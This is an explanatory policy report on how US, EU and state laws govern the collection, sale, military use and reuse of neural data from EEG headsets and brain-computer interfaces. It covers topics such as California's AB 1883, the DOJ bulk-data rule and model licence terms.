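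The AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Its ban on inferring emotions at work would therefore not stop an army from monitoring its soldiers' stress with a purpose-built system. But a company that also sells the system to civilian employers has to follow the Act for those sales.

Convention 108+ would narrow the European gap. It covers national security in principle and lets governments restrict particular rights only where necessary and proportionate. But as of June 2026, it did not yet have enough ratifications to take effect.

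US agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for historical records of a phone's location. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to location data it bought. A report declassified in 2023 confirmed that the intelligence agencies buy large amounts of commercial data about people, including Americans. In 2024 they adopted a framework that adds safeguards for purchases of sensitive data but does not prohibit them. No published document shows an agency buying neural data, and the market for it may still be too small to interest the agencies.

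The Creative Commons licence on the Healthy Brain Network's main EEG releases does not exclude armed forces. Even a non-commercial licence might not exclude them, because it restricts use aimed at commercial advantage or payment, and a government laboratory can plausibly say it has neither aim. A defence contractor developing a product would find that argument harder to make. Licensors can ban military use and later waive the ban. Meta's licence for its Llama language models prohibited military uses until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors.

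### Consent in military research

The Defense Department follows the Common Rule's requirements on ethics review and consent. A separate statute bars the department from spending money on experiments on people without their consent, with narrow exceptions for research that may benefit the person. Department policy also forbids commanders to influence whether their subordinates take part. Aue told Sternstein that participants in his laboratory's studies with Neurable "are fully informed" and that the laboratory anonymises their EEG.

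An executive order now requires intelligence agencies to follow federal guidelines on human research and to document consent. These are serious protections, and they respond to past abuses. Genser points to MKUltra, the Cold War programme in which the CIA tested LSD and other drugs on soldiers and civilians, permanently harming some of them.

The Common Rule excludes "authorized operational activities" in support of defence and intelligence missions. A pilot asked to test a headset in a study can refuse. If the Air Force later issues the same headset as standard equipment, the rule may no longer apply, and refusing might mean disobeying an order. Aue acknowledges that people will need to discuss ethical use and "what military doctrine might entail". Those discussions would be more useful before any system enters service.

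The research rules protect the soldier who wears the headset, but they don't protect everyone whose data is reused. People whose old recordings trained the headset's software are not research subjects if nobody can readily identify them.

### Montana's limits on government and foreign storage

Montana's neural data law is the only one among the six states with detailed limits on government access. Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) lets government agencies collect, store, use or disseminate neural data only under a specific state law, a search warrant or an investigative subpoena. Its definition of an agency includes the federal government, so on a literal reading the Air Force would need a Montana statute before it could run a headset study at its base in Great Falls. A court would very likely refuse to enforce that against a federal agency, but the rule should bind Montana's own police.

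Under the law, companies must also require valid legal process before they give neural data to any government agency without the customer's express consent. This provision is more promising because it regulates the seller. Cooley reads a related provision as requiring a warrant or a court-issued subpoena based on probable cause, unless the consumer has waived their privacy. A headset company that sold recordings to an intelligence agency without consent or legal process would violate the law if it were covered. It may not be, because the law still defines covered companies by their involvement in genetic testing or genetic data.

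The ban on storing recordings in countries that are sanctioned or foreign adversaries may apply more widely. Most of the consent provisions impose duties on "an entity", but this one states that neural data collected from residents in Montana "may not be stored" in those countries. A regulator could therefore argue that it covers a company that sells only headsets. Even then, the ban concerns where the recordings are stored, so an engineer in Shanghai who logged in to a server in Oregon might not violate it, though the separate requirement of consent for foreign transfers could apply.

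### UNESCO and peaceful use

UNESCO's national commissions list "the peaceful use of neurotechnology" among the Recommendation's main characteristics. They also cite a paragraph saying that governments should prevent neurotechnology from being used for social control, coerced conformity, and "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) names use "in military or security settings" as a risk of misuse.

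The commissions' guide has sections on medicine, consumers, work and children, but none on armed forces. The general language would let an intelligence agency say that its surveillance is lawful and not arbitrary, or an army describe a fatigue monitor as protecting its own soldiers. The Recommendation is also not legally binding, as Inside Privacy notes. Its provisions on work are more precise and would be a better basis for criticising Neurable's off-duty monitoring, if governments accept that these provisions cover soldiers.

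### Does the bulk data rule reach neural data?

The Justice Department's 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data is a binding national security measure. It restricts transactions that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies connected with them, access to large sets of Americans' data. The department says these countries can buy such data to analyse Americans' lifestyles, spending habits and financial problems.

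Neural data are not one of the six categories in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data*, but they could fall under two of them. Biometric identifiers are the weaker possibility. Their definition, which NIH (2025) quotes in a draft policy, covers physical characteristics that are used to recognise people and "are enrolled in a biometric system". This would include an EEG password but not an ordinary headband recording.

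Health data are a better fit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal health data* (2025) covers health information that "indicates, reveals, or describes" someone's physical or mental condition, and lists bodily functions, psychological history, test results and exercise logs as examples. A hospital EEG counts as a test result. A sleep recording probably counts too, because it measures a bodily function and can reveal a disorder. A focus score or an EMG recording of hand gestures is more doubtful.

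The department mostly declined to narrow this definition. According to the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), one commenter wanted to remove "social, psychological, behavioral" information and exercise logs, which they thought could not threaten national security. The department replied that foreign intelligence services could use such information for blackmail, and that researchers and reporters had used exercise logs to track American troops abroad. It did change the proposed rule's coverage of information that "relates to" a health condition, after a commenter pointed out that this might include a supermarket purchase of tissues.

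The rule's main strength is that it covers data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". It does so because a hostile government may be able to re-identify the people the data came from. Most privacy laws exempt de-identified data. Genser expects better AI to make leaked EEG easier to re-identify, which is a good reason to cover it even if few people could identify anyone from EEG today.

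The protection usually depends on how many people the data covers, though. Biometric Update's *Sensitive data protections expand under sweeping new DOJ rules* gives the thresholds as more than 10,000 Americans for health data and more than 1,000 for biometric identifiers. An American company could therefore sell 9,000 customers' sleep recordings to a Chinese AI developer, but not 12,000. There is no minimum for sensitive data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent government staff, including soldiers.

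Some transactions are allowed if the company meets federal security requirements, for example by encrypting or masking the data well enough. It may then give a Chinese cloud supplier access to its recordings under a vendor contract. Montana's storage ban has no such exception and applies no matter how many people's data is stored.

The rule also excludes data already available to the public through unrestricted, open-access repositories. A Chinese military laboratory can therefore download the same open EEG as anyone else. NIH's *Implementation Update* barred institutions in the six countries from the agency's controlled archives starting in April 2025, and the December draft would put more types of data, including images of the head, behind access controls. The draft does not list EEG by name, but EEG might count as health data. Researchers could still share such data openly if participants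 had explicitly agreed and the researchers' institution found the risk very low. They would not have to withdraw data they had already shared.

Both the bulk data rule and NIH's controls ask which country the recipient is connected to. Neither excludes an American defence contractor.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department named BCIs as a possible emerging technology in 2018 and asked for public comments on specific export controls in October 2021, but it does not seem to have adopted any. More general rules still apply, including the restrictions on the Chinese military institutes.

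These export controls apply more clearly to hardware and software than to brain recordings. They cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and a person's EEG does not clearly qualify. A decoder is software, so exporting one could require a licence, especially if the customer is a military body in China. But the controls generally exclude published software, so they may not cover a brain foundation model that anyone can download.

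### A worked route: from a headband to a defence contractor

Suppose an American company has 20,000 customers across several states who use its EEG headband to score their sleep. The company removes their names and sells the recordings to an American AI developer. The developer trains a fatigue model and licenses it to a defence contractor, which adapts it for pilots. Each step in this hypothetical route is technically plausible.

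| Step | Main rules that apply | Who can still stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| The company records sleep | State rules on notice and consent; FTC Act | Customers, by refusing or deleting |
| It de-identifies the recordings | Conditions for de-identification in state law | The company |
| It sells them to the developer | Ban on re-identification; the sale contract | The company, if its contract limits military use |
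| The developer trains a model | The sale contract | The developer |
| It licenses the model to the contractor | The licence; export controls if the model goes abroad | The developer, if its licence limits the contractor |
| The contractor tests it on pilots | Rules on human research | Pilots, by refusing to take part |
| The Air Force puts it into service | Mostly military law and policy | The Air Force |

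Laws such as Delaware's could block a sale of customers' recordings, but most state laws stop treating the recordings as personal data once the names are removed. Arnold & Porter quotes the senators who wrote to the FTC in 2025 as saying that neural data can reveal mental health conditions and emotional states "even when anonymized". If they are right, removing the names protects customers from exposure but leaves most of the information a military developer would want.

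The company has the last good opportunity to prevent military use, because it can ban it in the sale contract and require the developer to include the same ban in any licence. No state neural data law requires the company to do this. A customer's later request to delete their data would be unlikely to affect the model, and the contractor may never know whose sleep data was used to train it.

The route would be harder if the developer were Chinese. The bulk data rule would then probably block the sale, since there are more than 10,000 customers and the recordings are plausibly health data. The rule might also cover a later licence. In one of its examples, licensing a chatbot to a prohibited buyer is a violation if the seller should have known that the chatbot can reproduce the health data in its training set. The rule would be much harder to apply to a model that only outputs a fatigue score.

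Montana customers might have more protection. The legislature found that each brain is unique and that neural data may therefore be linked to an identifiable person. Perhaps for that reason, the law's exception for de-identified research data mentions only genetic data, so the company might still need customers' consent to sell their neural data even after removing their names. This protection applies only if the law covers the company.

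If the headband company had European customers, it would need a legal basis under the GDPR to de-identify and sell their recordings, because it would still hold the originals. The finished model would probably fall outside the GDPR if it were anonymous, and outside the AI Act once the contractor sold it exclusively for military use.

A company that serves both consumers and the military would not need to sell its customers' data to use it for military work. Neurable is building its Air Force monitor from technology in its consumer headphones, although neither the award record nor Sternstein's article indicates that it uses customers' recordings. If a company did train a military model on its customers' identifiable data, state rules on using data for new purposes would still apply, and in Colorado or Vermont it would probably have to ask customers' permission first. It could avoid many of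 these requirements by removing customers' names from the data before training.

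## Rules that restrict uses instead of types of data

Most of a company's duties depend on what kind of data it holds, so it can avoid many of them by removing customers' names. A legislature could instead regulate what people do with the data. It could forbid particular uses, such as dismissing a driver over a drowsiness score, whether the score came from an EEG headband or a camera. Or it could allow only the uses on an approved list.

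US law already includes both bans on particular uses of data and rules that allow only listed uses. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers from using genetic information to hire, fire or promote people, and health insurers from using it to set premiums. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a credit bureau may supply a report on someone only for the purposes the act lists, such as a loan application, and an employer who wants a report needs the person's written permission.

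### The case for regulating uses

In *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), published in The Transmitter, José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi in Chile, argues to his fellow neuroscientists for rules based on use. Definitions of neural data differ from state to state, which complicates the work of laboratories that collect and share recordings. Muñoz thinks use-based rules would protect both the researchers and the people they record, "without freezing science". The burden on laboratories is probably lighter at present than this suggests, because the state laws mostly exempt research.

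He starts from Girardi's case, in which the court restricted the use of data for research. This makes it an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to exempt researchers.

Solove's objection to neural data laws is part of a broader one. In his 2024 article *Data Is What Data Does*, he argues that almost any data can reveal something sensitive once a company combines them with other data. He concludes that a list of sensitive types will always be arbitrary and that the law should be based on use, harm and risk. This approach would cover the employer who replaces a headband with an eyelid camera, because a driver dismissed over the result loses the job with either device.

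The neurotechnology industry has a commercial reason to favor restricting uses, because rules that apply to every technology would place the same duties on makers of watches and phones. *Beyond neural data* (Pintarelli and Oxley, 2025) makes a similar case, and Thomas Oxley is the chief executive of Synchron, which makes brain implants. His commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises legislators on mental privacy and doesn't sell implants, says in LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) that neural data currently reveal less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate.

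A ban on a use also applies whether or not someone who needs a job consents to that use. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) warns that treating neural data as a tradable asset could make handing over the data a normal condition of employment, insurance or access to a service.

Some evidence suggests that people who volunteer for research don't object to sharing their data in itself. In *Open sharing of data at a Canadian neuroscience institute*, Addis, Glube and colleagues (2026) looked at 33 studies that let participants choose whether to share their data for unspecified future use. More than 98% of the 2,912 participants agreed. If that is typical, blocking all reuse would frustrate nearly everyone to protect a few, and it would make more sense to restrict the uses people fear. However, people who are willing to share data with a hospital-based research institute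 may not be as willing to share it with headset companies. Because the future uses were unspecified, participants also weren't asked about particular ones, such as detecting drowsiness in drivers or military use.

### Governing the infrastructure

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, thinks laws about handling individual records regulate the wrong unit. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, focuses on "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning everything used to collect neural data and reuse them to build and run AI products, including devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices. The Group argues that these systems can adapt to a person and influence them through continuous feedback, which laws about individual records were never designed to govern.

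An advantage of this approach is that it covers the trained model, which most data laws do not address. A regulator with authority over the infrastructure could ask where a company's decoder came from and who licenses it, even if the company had deleted every recording.

The Group still supports protection by data type. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the Group's five recommendations. One is to define neural data and inferences drawn from them under EU data protection law and to strengthen their protection. Another is to protect people from disproportionate control where others use such data in "consequential contexts", which is a rule about use. The other three call for responsible development of brain foundation models, more public capacity to govern them, and a review of whether existing EU law is adequate. The recommendations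 do not bind the Commission, and "infrastructure" is such a broad term that a regulator would still need to choose which acts to forbid. The Group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed and wants rules proportionate to them.

### Hidden uses, unlisted uses and old copies

Use is much harder to observe than collection. An investigator can download an app to see whether it asks for consent, but can't tell from outside whether the company uses a stored EEG to score sleep or to test advertisements. Companies can also expand their use of brain data without new equipment. Alexander Kies, who studies workplace neurotechnology at RWTH Aachen University, told LAist that he expects employers to begin by monitoring fatigue and then use brain data in management decisions. By then, workers will struggle to tell whether the monitoring protects or controls them.

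The law can require companies to disclose some uses of data. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender or employer who turns someone down because of a report must tell them that the report was a reason. A similar rule would let a driver learn that they lost a job because of a drowsiness score. The European Commission used a more expensive approach to restrict uses inside a company when it approved Google's purchase of Fitbit in 2020. Google promised not to use European customers' health data from Fitbit devices for advertising for ten years, to store those data separately, and to give an independent trustee access to its records and staff. A headset maker could accept the same terms, but regulators can't assign a trustee to every start-up.

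Legislators also can't list uses that nobody has thought of, and they sometimes omit known ones. The 2008 genetics act left out life, disability and long-term care insurance, so an insurer selling those policies could still ask about a genetic test unless state law prevented it. Licensing is safer here because it forbids unlisted uses by default. However, good new uses have to wait for permission, and legislators tend to respond by permitting a broad category such as "scientific research", which covers many product developers too.

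Someone who downloaded an open EEG archive in 2020 will still have the copy if a legislature bans some use of it in 2030. In one respect, a use rule works better here than a right to deletion, since it applies to whoever holds the copy and doesn't require anyone to find it first. But it won't bind a holder abroad, and a later legislature can repeal it. Neither problem arises with a recording that a company never made, or deleted after a week. This seems to be the best reason to keep limits on collection and retention, even if one agrees with Solove about everything else.

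### California's AB 1883

California has now enacted a use rule for workplaces. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, as the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) records, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the final text, which forbids an employer to use a workplace surveillance tool that uses AI on employees for either of these purposes:

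- recognising, inferring or predicting a person's emotional state;
- collecting neural data.

Both public and private employers have to comply. A "surveillance tool" is almost any system that gathers information about employees by means other than a person watching them. The definition of neural data is the same as in the state's privacy act.

The ban on reading emotions applies to any source of data, so an employer can't avoid it by using a camera or a pulse sensor. The ban on neural data is a hybrid because it forbids one type of data, but only in one setting. Neither ban stops an employer from estimating fatigue from a driver's eyelids, as long as fatigue doesn't count as an emotion.

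The act has no exception for workers who consent. LAist reports that SAP used Emotiv's technology to tailor staff training, Dell used brain data to personalise breaks, and the property company JLL used it to study office layouts. Emotiv says that all three were experiments and that it opposes coercive surveillance. Similar projects in California will probably be unlawful from January.

Read literally, the act may also unintentionally ban some assistive devices at work. The Californian company Cognixion makes a headset that lets people with ALS use Slack and Outlook with their eyes, head movements and brain signals. An employer that bought one for a disabled employee would arguably be using an AI tool that collects neural data. Officials seem very unlikely to pursue that employer, but legislators could easily have written an express exception.

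The safety clause is badly drafted. It lets employers use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. If safety is a separate exception, as LAist described it in August, a trucking company may put EEG headbands on its drivers to detect drowsiness. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) reads the clause as allowing safety tools only if they fall outside the ban's specifications. On that reading, the headbands are banned and the clause adds almost nothing.

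The bill's history supports both readings. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an early version as allowing safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer such things as emotional state, and the final text does not clearly include that condition. According to its official summary, a later draft exempted tools used "to ensure safety" from the whole act, but legislators then removed those words from the exemption. The word "otherwise" slightly favours the wider reading. The choice of reading matters because employers now use brain monitoring mostly to detect fatigue or loss of focus. SmartCap headbands, for example, track alertness in trucking and mining. Under the wider reading, the act also does not clearly stop a firm that collected recordings for safety from later using them to judge performance, because it bans collecting neural data but does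 not address reusing it.

**Defence.** The act also exempts the development of aircraft for national airspace and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only if the surveillance is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. A defence contractor could therefore monitor its engineers' brains if a Pentagon contract included a requirement that made the monitoring necessary, but not merely because it makes missiles.

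**Penalties.** An employer faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the act, and in court they can seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)* notes that amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed employees' own right to sue. Barnes & Thornburg point out that the total penalty depends on how officials count violations. A firm with 200 drivers would owe at most $100,000 if each driver counted as one violation, but $25 million if each driver's 250 shifts a year counted separately. Workers can report this breach more easily than most because they would notice a headband.

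The act is a much narrower version of the original bill. Earlier versions would have restricted facial and gait recognition and barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer religion, disability or veteran status. Local governments, hospitals, grocers and wine growers opposed the bill, arguing that it would prevent them from ensuring safe driving and detecting theft. Supporters had reason to compromise because the year before, legislators had removed neural data from SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work, to win votes, and Newsom had vetoed the bill anyway.

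The surviving text of AB 1883 does little to limit secondary use. Like the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, it removes employers as customers for certain products but leaves developers free to train those products. It doesn't expressly require the deletion of recordings that an employer collected unlawfully, or of a model that a supplier built from them, though a court might order deletion as part of an injunction.

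Another measure that Newsom signed the same day may help the dismissed driver more. It forbids employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, and it applies whether the AI's data came from a headband or a camera. However, a manager might satisfy the rule by glancing at the score and agreeing with it.

### The California bill on purpose

California's SB 44, introduced by Senator Thomas Umberg, would have required any business that makes a BCI available in the state to use the neural data collected through it only for the purpose for which the data were collected. The business would also have had to delete the data once that purpose was accomplished (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Brain-computer interfaces*, 2025). The campaign group Oakland Privacy, which sponsored the bill, stressed that it would also apply to companies too small to be covered by the state's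 privacy act.

The existing act lets a company add an incompatible purpose if it gives customers notice. SB 44 did not allow this, and the committee's analysis mentions no exception for customers who agree to a new use. The bill was stricter than anything a state has enacted. A company that had collected EEG only to score sleep could not have used it to train a driver alert, and would presumably have had to delete each recording soon after scoring it.

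But the bill had two large gaps. First, it defined a BCI as a system that allows "direct communication and control" between a brain and an external device. A sleep headband that only records doesn't control anything, so its maker could have claimed that the bill didn't apply. Second, as in Delaware and Vermont, the company would have written the purpose itself. If that purpose was "to score sleep and improve our algorithms", the duty to delete might never arise, because improving an algorithm has no definite end.

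A strict version could have harmed patients. If someone with a speech implant later decided to donate old recordings, the company might already have had to delete them.

No legislator seems to have voted against SB 44. The committee received no timely opposition, and the California Hospital Association's *SB 44 (Umberg, D-Santa Ana)* says that amendments removed the association's concerns. On 5 May 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 to place the bill on its suspense file, where it holds bills that would cost the state money, and on 23 May it decided to keep the bill there. LegiScan's *CA SB44* lists the bill as having failed on 2 February 2026, when it went back to the Secretary of the Senate under a rule that removes bills that haven't left their first chamber. The committee doesn't have to explain why it holds a bill, so the reason may have been the cost of enforcement or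 something else.

Other states have considered narrower bans. Arnold & Porter describe a 2025 Massachusetts bill that would have banned using neural data for targeted advertising, and a Minnesota bill that would have stopped companies from using a BCI to bypass a person's conscious decisions. The advertising ban is the more practical of the two. Farahany worries that bans on sales would miss a company as large as Meta, which can use its brain data for its own advertising and never sell them. The Massachusetts bill would have covered that case.

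### Controls on reuse after sharing

Once recordings leave the organisation that made them, limits on their use work only if someone can still see how they are used and enforce those limits.

**Access committees** usually control who can use research archives, by approving or rejecting the projects that applicants describe. A committee knows only what the applicant chooses to write, so it seldom detects a breach itself. In the ABCD case, the misuse came to light largely because the people responsible published papers, which a company training a private model does not do. If the committee does discover a breach, it can withdraw access and inform the researcher's employer. These penalties matter a lot to an academic, but less to a start-up that already has the files. A panel held by the International Neuroethics Society (2021) discussed having a data trustee or databank manage consent. A trustee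 could refuse a use on behalf of thousands of people, but it would depend on the same application forms.

**Data-use agreements** turn the committee's conditions into a contract. The archive can sue for breach, demand deletion of the data and, if the contract allows it, send in auditors. Few archives can afford routine audits, so they would normally learn of a breach from a whistleblower. The people recorded are rarely parties to the contract and usually can't enforce it.

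In 2020, researchers at Facebook showed that they could alter images almost invisibly so that a model trained on them carried a statistical trace, which the owner of the images could test for later. An EEG archive could try marking its recordings in the same way. Nobody seems to have shown that such a mark would survive the filtering and resampling that developers apply to brain recordings, so the method needs more research before an archive could rely on it as a safeguard.

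**Secure analysis environments** let researchers work on the archive's own computers without receiving the files. The operator keeps logs, so it can notice an unapproved project much more easily than a committee can. Under the European Health Data Space, the access body can cancel a permit and exclude the user for up to five years, and using the data for a prohibited purpose can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

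The trained model is again the difficulty. An operator can check a table of averages by eye, but nobody can tell what a model might later do by reading its several million weights. Once the model leaves the operator's system, the operator can no longer log how it is used. The operator could instead keep the model on its system and let outsiders send new recordings to score, which would allow it to monitor every use. Developers who want to sell a product would probably dislike that.

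**Training on the device** keeps the recordings with the person who made them. In federated learning, the company sends its current model to each headset or phone. Each device adjusts the model using its own recordings and sends back only the adjusted weights, and the company combines them:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from device k, nₖ is the number of recordings on that device, n is the total across all devices, and w is the new shared model. The process then repeats. The returned weights can reveal information about the recordings, so a careful company encrypts them so that its server can recover only their sum, or adds random noise.

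This leaves the company with no archive to sell, but it doesn't limit what the company can train the shared model to do. With one software update, the company could have every headset start training a drowsiness detector instead of a sleep scorer. Independent security researchers could inspect an app's network traffic and catch it secretly uploading raw EEG, but they would find a change of training task much harder to spot. In either case, the likely consequence in the United States is an FTC action for deception, if the company had promised otherwise.

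A simpler design for workplaces limits what the employer receives. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* recommends showing support staff only minimal indicators of a person's state and not reusing raw EEG for discipline or productivity scores. If a headset only buzzed when a driver grew drowsy and stored nothing, a manager would have no record to reinterpret.

**Licence terms on models** are the only one of these controls that stays attached to a decoder when it is passed on. The BigScience project, which released the BLOOM language model in 2022, forbade a list of uses and required anyone who shared a modified version to forbid them too. The developer of a brain foundation model could forbid workplace monitoring or military use in the same way. It would learn of a breach only if the product's maker named the model or someone recognised the model's behaviour.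 It could then end the licence and sue. How much a court would award is unclear, partly because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights. A developer can also waive its terms, as Meta did for US defence agencies, and the people whose recordings trained the model have no say.

One proposal would give those people a claim of their own. *Canadian copyright protections for neurodata* concludes from a hypothetical case that a person recorded may hold moral rights in the data. In copyright, these are personal rights to credit and to the integrity of a work, and they can remain after someone has given up the economic rights. They would let the person object to certain harmful uses without owning the data. The copyright reasoning is doubtful for an EEG, but the article also suggests that legislatures could create a similar right. A patient who found out about a use could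 then object to it in a way that most archive contracts don't allow.
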